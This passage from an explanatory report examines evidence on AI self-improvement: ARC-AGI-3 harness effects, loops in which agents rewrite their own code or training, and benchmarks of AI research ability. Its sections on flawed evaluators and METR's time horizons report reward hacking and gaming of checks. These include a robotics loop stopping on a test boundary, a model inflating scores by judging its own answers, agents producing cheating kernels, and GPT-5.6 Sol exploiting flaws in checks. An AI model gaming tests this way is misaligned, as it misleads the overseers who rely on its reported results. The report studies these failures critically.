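| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard-harness scores for October and November are less certain because they come from Faisal, writing on a small news site. The 97.7% for Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, a table that doesn't name the harness, but the score is too high to be from the standard harness.

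With its developer's context management, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a leading model has worked out how a game operates, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize says it had expected people to remain more efficient, even against a model that could finish the games.

Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted and another $5 for each one they completed. Astra therefore cost roughly 20 times as much as a typical person, although it needed less experience. AlphaZero had needed vastly more experience than any person but finished in hours.

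### What the two harnesses show about human support

OpenAI's July experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol shows why the harness matters so much. The official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see a list of past moves with brief notes, but had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest parts. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises old material when space runs short. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

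The difference was even clearer with Astra, which gained far more from keeping its earlier thoughts than from reasoning more at each move. On the standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning it was set to do before answering. With OpenAI's context management, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including the one with no extra reasoning.

The weights were the same, so the difference of 37 percentage points came from software that people wrote. Part of what looked like slow learning was a poor memory that people had designed. This supports the learning-limit claim in one way, but it also shows that such a limit can disappear quickly, because OpenAI only turned on two settings it already used in its own products and didn't need a new way of training.

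It matters whether the support is general or made for the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, responded to OpenAI's results by saying that general settings are fair if any customer can use them, but harnesses containing knowledge of the benchmark are not. In the foundation's own tests, the builders of one special-purpose harness had, in effect, done some of the learning for Claude Opus 4.6. The harness raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another.

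A more flexible human-built harness can help models a great deal. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, check its predictions against what happened, and use it to plan. They report 99% with two Claude models whose weights they didn't change, though only on the public games and without independent confirmation. By contrast, Tufa Labs, which won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition, found in an earlier round that hand-made tools did harm and credited its gains mainly to better underlying models, according to ARC Prize.

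High scores may also partly reflect practice on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public and could have trained it on such puzzles, though there is no proof that it did. On Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It did very well on a puzzle with common mechanics, but worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on puzzles of the same type.

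If so, some of the experience that ARC-AGI-3 doesn't count took place during training. People also bring years of experience to the games, so the comparison still has some value, but it's hard to tell from it how well the models would learn something really new. The games also have fixed rules and a definite end, and the foundation designed them to take a person no more than about 20 minutes. Notes and summaries can hold what a model needs to remember for that long. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether they could replace the expertise that a researcher builds up over years.

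## Experiments in which AI systems revise their own code or training

Since GPT-6 Astra did so much better on ARC-AGI-3 with better software around it, an obvious next experiment is to let an AI system rewrite that software itself, or rewrite the code and data used to train a model. Nearly all such experiments are bounded loops with the same steps:

1. People supply a working system, a set of tasks and a way to score the results.
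2. A language model reads the scores and logs so far and proposes a change, usually by writing code.
3. Software runs the changed system on the tasks.
4. An evaluator scores it.
5. A rule decides whether to keep the change, and the loop returns to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The AI system does step 2, which used to require a skilled engineer. Before the loop starts, people normally choose the tasks, the evaluator, the budget and the rule for keeping changes.

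*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) logs 13 rounds of edits to the scaffold of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B. Each round produced two proposed edits, and the loop kept at most one. The model's score on 48 tasks started at 0.156. It rose to 0.204 after an edit that corrected the format of its submissions, to 0.221 after one that added a file of lessons, and to 0.225 after a third. In three later rounds, neither proposal was good enough to keep. At one point, a change in the model's context limit lowered the score of an unchanged scaffold from 0.305 to 0.269, a bigger difference than the second and third edits had made together. Comparisons between rounds therefore mean little unless everything else stays the same.

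### Agents that rewrite agents

In 2007 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change would help. Nobody can prove this for most changes to a real AI system, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

The experiment started with a simple coding agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each iteration, software picked an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent studied the logs of its own attempts, chose a feature to add and wrote it into its own code. The new agent then tried 10 problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in open-source software, and went on to as many as 200 if it did well. Agents could change their tools, instructions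 and way of working, but not Claude's weights, the tests or how the software picked agents from the archive.

The run lasted 80 iterations and about two weeks, with what Zhang and colleagues call "significant API costs". The best agent solved 50.0% of the problems, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. Its new abilities included viewing part of a file instead of the whole, and having a model pick the best of several attempts. A competent engineer might have added the same features, and the researchers had deliberately started with a very basic agent. The final version was about as good as the best open-source agent whose results SWE-bench's maintainers had reproduced, but worse than the leading commercial ones.

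The new features also helped other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of the problems and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², which uses two nested loops to improve an agent that does machine learning research. In the inner loop, the research agent has a fixed amount of money to improve a program, such as one that trains a model to make predictions. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code, and software keeps the new version only if its average score is the highest so far.

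An unattended eight-day run produced 99 proposed changes and kept seven. The research agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 scored by a production agent that people at Weco AI, the company behind AIDE², had spent two years developing. Of two further runs, one kept two changes and the other kept four.

The original agent always built on its highest-scoring solution and put the whole history of its work into its main prompts. The final agent divides its effort among five strategies and works from short summaries, which made typical prompts 7 to about 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark. Shorter prompts cost less, so the same budget can pay for more attempts. Some of the other changes had no effect. For example, one new rule was meant to stop the agent from choosing solutions that scored well by luck, but it changed none of the agent's choices when the researchers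 replayed it on later runs.

In Weco's eight-day run, a human-built agent did all the rewriting. The research agent it rewrote got better at machine learning tasks, but worked on improving its own successor only in a separate experiment.

### Changing how a model is trained

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, has had the clearest practical benefit. It keeps a population of programs, has language models propose changes to them, and builds on the versions that score best. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve made an important kernel in Gemini, Google's main AI model, 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Google Cloud reports that a scheduling method AlphaEvolve found recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing power worldwide.

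The kernel multiplies large grids of numbers, and AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide them into pieces that suit the chip. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve worked only from measured running times, without a description of the hardware.

AlphaEvolve made one kernel used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut the overall training time by 1%. A 23% increase in speed cuts the kernel's running time by about 19%, so the kernel must have taken up only about 5% of the training time, and even eliminating it would save no more than that. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models, so Gemini is helping to speed up its own training, but finishing that training 1% sooner doesn't make Gemini better at proposing the next kernel. The saving in engineers' time may matter more, because Google DeepMind says that days of automated experiments replaced weeks of expert work.

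A-Evolve-Training, the system that improved a 30-billion-parameter model over four rounds, could change much more of the training. In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) ran it at Amazon for several weeks on clusters of Nvidia H200 chips. In each round, eight identical agents worked separately. One repeated the baseline to measure how much scores varied by chance. The other seven tried changes to the training data, the settings or the choice of final version. Another agent then used the results to rewrite the search plan for the next round.

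The finished model scored 0.86 on the public leaderboard of a reasoning contest, up from 0.80 at the start. The best human entry scored 0.87. The model ranked eighth out of roughly 4,000 entries.

Every round restarted from the version that people had built. Only the written plan and a log of findings carried over, so the improved model played no part in the next round's research. Shi and colleagues had first tried a design closer to a human team, in which specialised agents built on each other's unfinished work. It failed because untracked differences piled up until nobody could tell which change had helped. This weakens the case for compounding gains, since the successful design worked partly by preventing the agents from building on each other's work.

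In July 2026, Frontis.AI and Tsinghua University trained the model that proposes the changes. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes OpenMLE, their collection of 5,758 machine learning tasks with hidden answers, along with software for training and search. The model practised drafting, improving, debugging and combining programs. Training made it more likely to produce the kinds of proposals that had worked well.

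The researchers tested their model, Frontis-MA1, on 22 past data-science competitions, allowing 12 hours for each on one consumer graphics card. It earned a medal in 60.61% of attempts, up from 39.39% for the model they had started with. A stronger search program raised this to 71.21%. On ten tasks from published scientific papers, Frontis-MA1 matched or beat the published result on seven. The original model did so on two, or five with a better search program, so software that people designed mattered as much as the training, at least on this small set.

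### How a score can rise without any improvement

One way is luck. Suppose a loop tests *N* changes that make no difference at all, and keeps any change that beats the best score so far. If the scores vary at random, the second system tested has a one in two chance of being the best yet, the third has a one in three chance, and so on. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, add up these chances:

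expected number of changes kept = 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(*N* + 1)

The loop would keep about four of 99 useless changes by chance. AIDE² kept seven, two and four changes in its three runs, so the number of accepted changes is weak evidence that it was improving. The estimate of four is rough because it assumes that the random errors in the scores are independent.

Better evidence comes from four benchmarks that AIDE² did not use to choose which versions to keep. The final agent beat the original on all of them. The largest gain was in weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the tasks used for selection. The final agent scored 0.793 there, compared with 0.262 for the original and 0.404 for Weco's human-built agent. On a benchmark of research code, however, the final agent and the human-built one scored about the same, at 19.9% and 19.6%.

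Selection also inflated the Darwin Gödel Machine's measured improvement. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues evaluated new agents on 50 problems from Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages. The success rate rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on those 50 problems, but from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, a gain about a third smaller.

A flawed evaluator can do more damage than luck. Chen and colleagues describe a robotics loop that kept accepting changes that passed its tests but never completed the intended task in 123 rounds. One test used a spherical boundary around the target, and the system learned to stop exactly on the sphere's surface. In another experiment, a model judged its own answers. The share it passed rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy on a hidden check stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same mistakes, so replacing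 one AI judge with another may not help much.

Hidden tests make cheating harder. In AIDE², the research agent sees one score while it works, but software grades its final solution on data that the agent cannot see. Srikanth and colleagues also checked for chip kernels that run fast in an isolated test but lose most of their advantage, or crash, in a real training program. The original agent cheated this way in 55% of cases and the final one in 32%, compared with 39% for the human-built agent. The drop is encouraging because the loop had never selected for it, although the researchers can't tell which changes caused it.

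A-Evolve-Training shows how far an internal score can drift from an outside one:

| Round | Internal score | Public leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

In round 3, agents found ways to raise scores on equation puzzles, the model's weakest area. The internal score reached a record high, but the leaderboard score barely improved. The plan for round 4 no longer included a higher internal score as a goal, and the leaderboard score improved slightly. But the system consulted the leaderboard throughout the campaign, so the leaderboard was not a fully held-out test either.

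A hidden test becomes less reliable with repeated use, because each decision to keep or reject a change reveals something about what the test rewards. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes a stricter rule called REUSE. The system proposing changes learns only whether each one passed, and the rule divides a fixed allowance for error among all the comparisons that might be made. Chen and colleagues report that false promotions in live experiments fell from as many as 20.7% under existing methods to none under REUSE.

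Many researchers skip such precautions. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement. By their count, 60% tested the result on tasks not used for any selection, but an AI assistant did much of the counting, and when people checked a random sample, the figure was only 45%. Just 22% of the 90 studies reported results on such tasks for two or more runs of the whole loop.

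### Does the improved system make better improvements?

Even if the gains are real, the new system may be better only at the tasks, and no better at improving AI systems. Zhang and colleagues assume that the two go together, because a better programmer should be better at rewriting an agent's code. This is plausible, but it doesn't always hold. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor to their system called the Huxley-Gödel Machine. Its designers had found that an agent's own benchmark score could be a poor guide to how well its descendants do, so it judges an agent by its descendants' performance instead.

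To find out whether the new version is better than the old one at improving AI systems, researchers have to give both the same fresh system to improve, with the same budget, and then test the results. Chen and colleagues call this a swap test. The starting system must be identical, because two systems with the same score may not be equally easy to improve. Suppose systems A and B have the same score, but B has an obvious fault, so either version can add 80 points to B and only 10 to A. If the old version works on A and the new one on B, the new one will look 70 points better even though the two are equally good.

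*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) says the budget should include the resources used to find and check the new improver. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends two versions of the test, one in which both improvers get the same data and one in which each collects its own, because a new improver might win just by finding better data.

Of the 90 studies, 26 claim to have produced a better improver, but only four of those ran a swap test with matched budgets. The table shows those four and AIDE², whose developers ran the test but did not claim success.

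| System | What the test compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| STOP | Original and self-improved program for improving code | New one better with GPT-4, but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral |
| MetaRSI | Original and updated improver, each working on a copy of one released system | New one added 7.2 points, old one 4.9 |
| Sivia | Original and learned method of updating the same skill | New one better |
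| MASS | Two generations of a model, each improving the same workflows | New one better, though two benchmarks with executable tests showed no gain from the wider system |
| AIDE² | Weco's human-built agent and an agent from halfway through the eight-day run | 0.782 for the human-built agent, 0.780 for the new one |

MetaRSI is the clearest success, with the updated improver producing a gain nearly 50% larger than the original's, but it covers only one step. For gains to compound, the advantage would have to grow over several generations, a condition that mathematical models of AI progress make more precise.

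In the AIDE² test, each agent drove the outer loop in three runs of 50 steps. The new agent came close to its final score after about 20 steps, while the human-built one took about 40. The runs varied too much for Srikanth and colleagues to draw a conclusion about speed, and they considered more runs prohibitively expensive. Cost is a general obstacle to testing recursion, since every data point requires another run of the whole loop.

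As a different control, Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine again with the original agent making every modification. In that run, progress soon slowed, while the full system kept improving. This suggests that letting the improver change helped, but the two runs soon had different agents to modify, so this isn't a clean comparison of an old improver with a new one.

Frontis-MA1 ran something close to a swap test, because the original and trained models had the same tasks, search program and time limit. The trained model was clearly better at improving small machine learning programs, but its developers did not have it train a better Frontis-MA1, the step needed for the model to improve itself. AlphaEvolve improved a kernel rather than AlphaEvolve itself. In A-Evolve-Training, only the plan and log could have made later rounds more productive, but Shi and colleagues ran one campaign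 and did not test the new plan against the old.

Current commercial models can improve a smaller model fairly reliably. In *RSIGym* (2026), six research agents had up to $500 a run to improve the same 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, and its score rose in 29 of 30 combinations of agent and benchmark. Since every agent had the same starting model and budget, the results also allow a rough comparison between generations of commercial models. OpenAI's Sol 6.1 scored 0.33 overall, up from 0.21 for Sol 6, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.45, slightly below the 0.48 of the earlier Opus 5. Doubling the budget helped in three of four cases, two of them only slightly.

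These results are strong evidence that AI systems can do this work, but much weaker evidence of recursive self-improvement, because people at the companies played a large part in making each new generation.

### Is this just optimisation?

Peter Bentley's point that self-improving programs have existed for decades applies to many of these experiments. Engineers have long used automatic search to choose a model's settings, and the process looks much the same when a language model proposes the changes.

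The usual reply is that a language model, unlike older search methods, isn't limited to a fixed set of options. Shi and colleagues say that searching such a set could not have produced one of their system's changes to the mix of training data. *Frontis-MA1* draws a similar contrast with older automated machine learning. Both are right that the search is much broader, which weakens the claim that these systems depend on human design, but a broader search can still run into diminishing returns.

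Shi and colleagues describe their result as "discovery, not only optimisation", because the system noticed that its internal score had become misleading and changed its plan. This is less impressive than it sounds, because people had already told the system, in instructions it could not edit, to treat the leaderboard as authoritative and to watch for gaps between it and the internal score. The agents did find out for themselves that the equation puzzles were not what was holding the model back, which would have been useful to a researcher.

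Other developers claim less. *Frontis-MA1* acknowledges that OpenMLE does not yet achieve recursive self-improvement and is better at optimising solutions than at judging which ideas deserve more work. The survey literature is also cautious. According to Chen and colleagues, Wu and colleagues find limited evidence of lasting and compounding improvement, and Ye and colleagues, who use "recursive self-improvement" in much the same strict sense as Yudkowsky, call for independent evaluation and full reporting of costs.

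Srikanth and colleagues do use the term for AIDE², because each accepted rewrite becomes the code that the next round edits. They also argue that gains will accelerate only if the new agents are better at running the loop than the agent that produced them, which their test could not establish. For now, they say, such loops shift part of the bottleneck from expert engineering to computing power. That could speed up research considerably without any recursion. But eight days of AIDE² did not simply replace two years of human work, because the agent doing the rewriting had taken people two years to build.

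## Scored tests of AI agents on machine learning research tasks

A scored test measures how good an agent is at research by giving it a task that takes hours or days, with a fixed goal, a starting program that already works, a limit on time or money, and an automatic score. For example, the agent might get a program that trains a small language model in ten minutes, and have eight hours to make the training as fast as possible without lowering the model's accuracy.

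A score like this means little by itself, because nobody knows whether cutting ten minutes to five is easy or hard. In the best tests, human experts attempt the same task with the same starting program, computers and time limit, but such tests are rare. METR (2026) says in a July note on measuring how well agents optimise things that most tests of AI research skills have no human score, or have one for only a single length of time, such as 8 or 40 hours.

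### Ahead on small budgets, behind on large ones

RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024, was an early test that compared AI agents and human experts under similar conditions. It has seven machine learning tasks and measures how scores rise with time spent on them. The agents of 2024 scored higher than the experts when both had two hours, but the experts overtook them when given more time.

METR explains this pattern by comparing possible improvements to apples on a tree. An agent that can reach only the low apples will pick them faster and more cheaply than a person, but it will then stop, while the person can reach higher. Running the agent again won't double the gain, because the second run will mostly find the same apples.

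Agents have improved greatly since 2024, but METR found the same pattern in July 2026 on a much harder problem, the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and spring 2026, contestants cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 steps, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR started its agents from record number 78, which took about 86 seconds, so contestants had already found most of the easy improvements.

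METR estimated each agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget. Interviews with two of the most active contestants suggested that a 1% speed-up took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Each of the six agents could spend around $10,000. The runs with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR timed the final programs again. GPT-5.5 achieved a real improvement of about 1%, and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

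The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. The cost given for humans covers only labour, while experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most agent runs, and METR admits that its setup probably wasted many of those experiments. But METR doubts that a cheaper setup would have led to bigger improvements, since the agents' progress had levelled off. A more important limitation is that the agents worked alone. An expert who used an agent to make the easy improvements might have done better than either could alone.

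### How much the starting point matters

Anthropic's own test gives a very different impression. The company gives each model it releases code that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor, and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025 and about 52 times in April 2026. The scores in between come from *Automating AI Research* by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders.

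| Date | Who did the work | Average speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 2.9 times |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5 times |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 30 times |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 52 times |
| For comparison | Skilled person, 4 to 8 hours | 4 times |

Based on this evidence, Anthropic calls Claude "superhuman" at optimising the steps of a clearly defined experiment. Models got much better at the task within a year. The comparison with people is less complete, because it reports how long a person needs to reach a fourfold speed-up, but not what speed-up the same person would reach in a week. People gained more from extra time than AI agents did on RE-Bench, so a week might narrow the gap, though a thirteenfold lead would be hard to close.

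Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold result as a speed-up of real training, because it depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. That effect can be large. People had already made the speedrun program more than 30 times faster, and Opus 4.8 improved it by only about 1.5%. Different models took the two tests, so the comparison isn't exact, but the starting code probably explains most of the difference in results.

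The code that a leading company uses to train its main models is more like the speedrun, because good engineers have worked on it for years. AlphaEvolve's 1% saving in Gemini's training time is about what one would expect for such code. A model that can make neglected code 50 times faster won't speed up the next large training run by that much, but it is still very useful to researchers, who write a lot of rough code for small experiments.

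### Competitions, and what makes one agent better than another

MLE-bench, a test from OpenAI, compares agents with many more people. It uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build programs that make the most accurate predictions from a dataset. Software ranks the agent's entry against the original leaderboard. The usual score is the share of attempts that would have won at least a bronze medal. According to Clark, the best score rose from 16.9% in October 2024 to 64.4% in February 2026.

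The people on those leaderboards worked under different conditions from the agents. They used the tools available at the time, and many were amateurs. Winners also often publish their methods, so a model's training data may include descriptions of good solutions. MLE-bench is therefore better for comparing agents with each other than with expert researchers.

Engineers can raise scores on MLE-bench without changing the underlying model. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, describe a research agent built at Meta to fix three weaknesses in earlier ones:

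- Earlier agents usually ran one experiment at a time and waited for it to finish, so on slow tasks they tried no more than about 20 programs a day. AIRA2 has eight workers with a GPU each, and every worker starts a new experiment as soon as it finishes the last.
- Earlier agents often reported their own scores, and used the same data both to guide the search and to choose the final entry. AIRA2 keeps 10% of the labelled data for guiding the search and another 10% for the final choice, and hides the answers in both from the workers.
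- Earlier agents followed fixed instructions such as "debug this program" and had one chance to respond. AIRA2's workers can examine the data, run small trials and fix errors before they submit anything.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested AIRA2 on 30 of the competitions and measured its percentile rank. An entry ranked *R* out of *N* scores 100 × (*N* − *R*)/(*N* − 1), so coming 11th out of 101 scores 90. AIRA2 averaged 81.5 after 24 hours, against 72.7 for the best earlier agent. Extra hardware can't fully explain the gap, because AIRA2 had already overtaken that agent after 24 GPU-hours (three hours on eight GPUs).

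Hambardzumyan and colleagues compared versions of AIRA2 with and without each of its three components and found that all three helped. They also conclude from the comparison that earlier agents often got worse on hidden data the longer they searched because scoring was noisy, so the agents chose programs that had scored well by luck. People had assumed that the agents were fitting their programs too closely to the data used for scoring. With reliable scores, AIRA2 kept improving, though slowly, and tripling the time to 72 hours raised its average to 83.1.

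As on ARC-AGI-3, software that people designed made a clear difference, though agents now write a lot of this kind of software themselves.

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) examines another part of an agent's design, its strategy for deciding what to try next. Six agents used the same language model (GPT-5.4), code editor and scoring system, so only their strategies differed. The 18 tasks cover ten areas of machine learning, including privacy, fairness and continual learning, and each starts from published research code. Every agent had three attempts at each task, with 100 experiments per attempt. The score is the improvement on hidden test data divided by the distance between the worst and best possible results, so raising accuracy from 60% to 79% would score 0.19.

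The AI Scientist v2, the most complex strategy, averaged 0.193, and Autoresearch, the simplest, averaged 0.192. The AI Scientist v2 explores a branching tree of ideas in four stages and keeps a journal. Autoresearch tries one change after another and keeps whatever raises the score. It did best on tasks where small changes often helped and got stuck where most changes failed. Zou and colleagues then built an agent that starts with the simple strategy and explores more widely only when progress stops, and it beat all six. Agents that spent more on the language model or ran for longer did not do significantly better.

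An agent that does well on one test may not do well on another. AIRA, a forerunner of AIRA2, came last on FML-bench, although Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe the system AIRA comes from as the best open-source agent on MLE-bench. AIRA may have done worse because it had to use the shared tools instead of its own. Together, the two studies suggest that reliable scoring and good tools matter more to an agent's success than a sophisticated search strategy.

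### Training a better model

PostTrainBench tests a larger piece of AI development. An agent receives a small open model that has only been pretrained and must train it to do well on a particular benchmark, for example in mathematics or programming. The human baseline is the finished version of the same model, which its developer's researchers trained and released.

According to Clark, the best agents in April 2026, which ran on Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored between 25% and 28%, while the human-trained versions scored 51%. The agents therefore reached about half of the human-trained versions' final score. Clark describes this as about half of the human improvement, but the share is smaller because the models could already answer some questions before the agents began. If the models started at 10%, for instance, the agents would have achieved between 37% and 44% of the human gain. The companies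 behind the human-trained versions presumably used much more computing power, but they were training a model for general use, while an agent could concentrate on one benchmark.

An agent can do well on such a test by choosing better data and settings, without changing how the model learns. AI4AI-Bench found that most agents still do not modify the core learning algorithm, according to Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese-language introduction to self-improving AI. This supports the dependence claim, since the most basic part of the design is still the one people made. But an expert with a deadline might also leave the algorithm unchanged, because a better setting improves results immediately, while a new algorithm may need hundreds of experiments before it beats the old one.

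OpenAI combines several tests of this sort into what it calls the RSI Index, for recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives scores for the three models in that family, from the flagship Sol to the cheapest, Luna, and for the older GPT-5.5:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging OpenAI's research systems | 50.0% | 50.8% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
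| Writing kernels | 29.3% | 22.4% | 49.2% | 61.1% |
| NanoGPT | 2.65% | 1.66% | 14.5% | 9.69% |
| PostTrainBench Lite | 38.8% | 29.6% | 51.5% | 50.3% |
| RSI Index | 41.7% | 41.9% | 56.3% | 57.9% |

Sol clearly improved on GPT-5.5 in all four tests, but an index of 57.9% is much harder to interpret. Huxiu points out that OpenAI has not published the full set of tasks, their weights or the formula, so the index is neither a pass rate nor a measure of how close a model is to recursive self-improvement.

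The published scores don't reproduce the index either. A plain average of the four tests would give Sol 47.3% and GPT-5.5 30.2%, and no weighted average can produce all four index values. Luna has a higher index than GPT-5.5 despite scoring lower on three tests and only slightly higher on the fourth. OpenAI must be including other tests or rescaling the results.

The table has no human score. Sol's 50.3% on PostTrainBench Lite isn't directly comparable to the 51% that people achieved on PostTrainBench, because these are different versions of the test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that none of the three models reaches the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

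### METR's time horizons

Every test so far has its own scale, which makes it hard to compare a medal rate with a speed-up. METR's time horizon puts many tasks on one scale by asking how long each would take a skilled person. METR pays professionals to complete tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, including some from RE-Bench, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. The curve has roughly this form:

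*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and *b* sets how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon.

A 12-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long an agent can work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among 12-hour tasks, rather than being even on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, which were the only tasks where running it again would have helped.

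METR's tasks are nearly too easy to measure the best models. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR gave only a lower bound of 16 hours, with a range of 8.5 to 55. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR now labels estimates above 16 hours as unreliable, and by early September 2026 its public list included no later model.

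Cheating caused a separate problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR said in June 2026 that it could not produce a robust horizon for the model. In a hypothetical case, a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length. It succeeds honestly in four, fails in three, and passes the other three by exploiting a flaw in the check. Its success rate is 40% if the evaluator counts the cheating attempts as failures, 70% if it counts them as successes, and 57% if it leaves them out. That task length could therefore be above or below the model's 50% horizon.

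Some critics think even the reliable horizons are misleading. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar. At 80%, the horizon of Mythos Preview falls to a little over three hours, according to Every's *The Fallacy of the 16-hour Agent*. If the same curve continued to 99%, the horizon would be only four or five minutes. That is a long extrapolation, and METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more short tasks to measure them. Marcus's objection matters most when results are hard to check. If a quick test reveals which attempts have failed, a model that succeeds half the time can still save a researcher a lot of work.

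Other critics object to the tasks themselves. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin cites METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real work: software can grade all of them, none involves other people or agents, and few require careful use of a scarce resource. METR also acknowledges that its professionals start without knowing the project, so a two-hour task is closer to what a new employee could do in two hours than to what somebody who knows the code could do.

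In November 2026, Naam tried to measure the gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own work. He estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating from METR's benchmark would suggest tasks 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of this gap comes from whose working time is used to measure a task's length, since Naam says an expert in the area may be up to ten times as fast as METR's professionals. Even allowing for the full factor of ten, the benchmark would overstate the length of real tasks that models can do by a factor of three or four. This estimate is rough because METR hasn't tested the newest models, so Naam had to infer their time horizons from another index.

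### What a fixed task leaves out

All these tests need a goal chosen in advance and a result that software can check. Both are often missing in real research. A researcher may have to decide whether a faster method is worth a small loss of accuracy, or whether a strange result is a discovery or a bug. The tests include no such decisions, so an agent with a perfect score might be good or bad at them.

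Ideas are also faster and cheaper to check in these tests than in the most important research. An agent on the NanoGPT speedrun can try an idea in under two minutes, although it needs several runs to be sure of a small gain. METR notes that nobody may know how well a new pretraining method works on a leading model until the company has spent millions of dollars on computing. An agent that succeeds by trying hundreds of ideas can't do so at that price. Researchers test ideas on small models first, and agents can help with that, but someone must still judge which results will hold at full size.

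Clark replies that most AI progress doesn't depend on brilliant judgement. Researchers enlarge a system, see what breaks, fix it and enlarge it again, and he thinks agents can already do much of this. He is probably right that fixed tasks make up a large share of the work, but under Amdahl's law the possible speed-up depends heavily on how large that share is.

A test with an answer key can't measure that share or show how well an agent handles the rest. To find out either, researchers have to give agents open questions, such as those in unpublished papers, and have experts judge the answers.

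## Open-ended research by AI agents, judged by researchers

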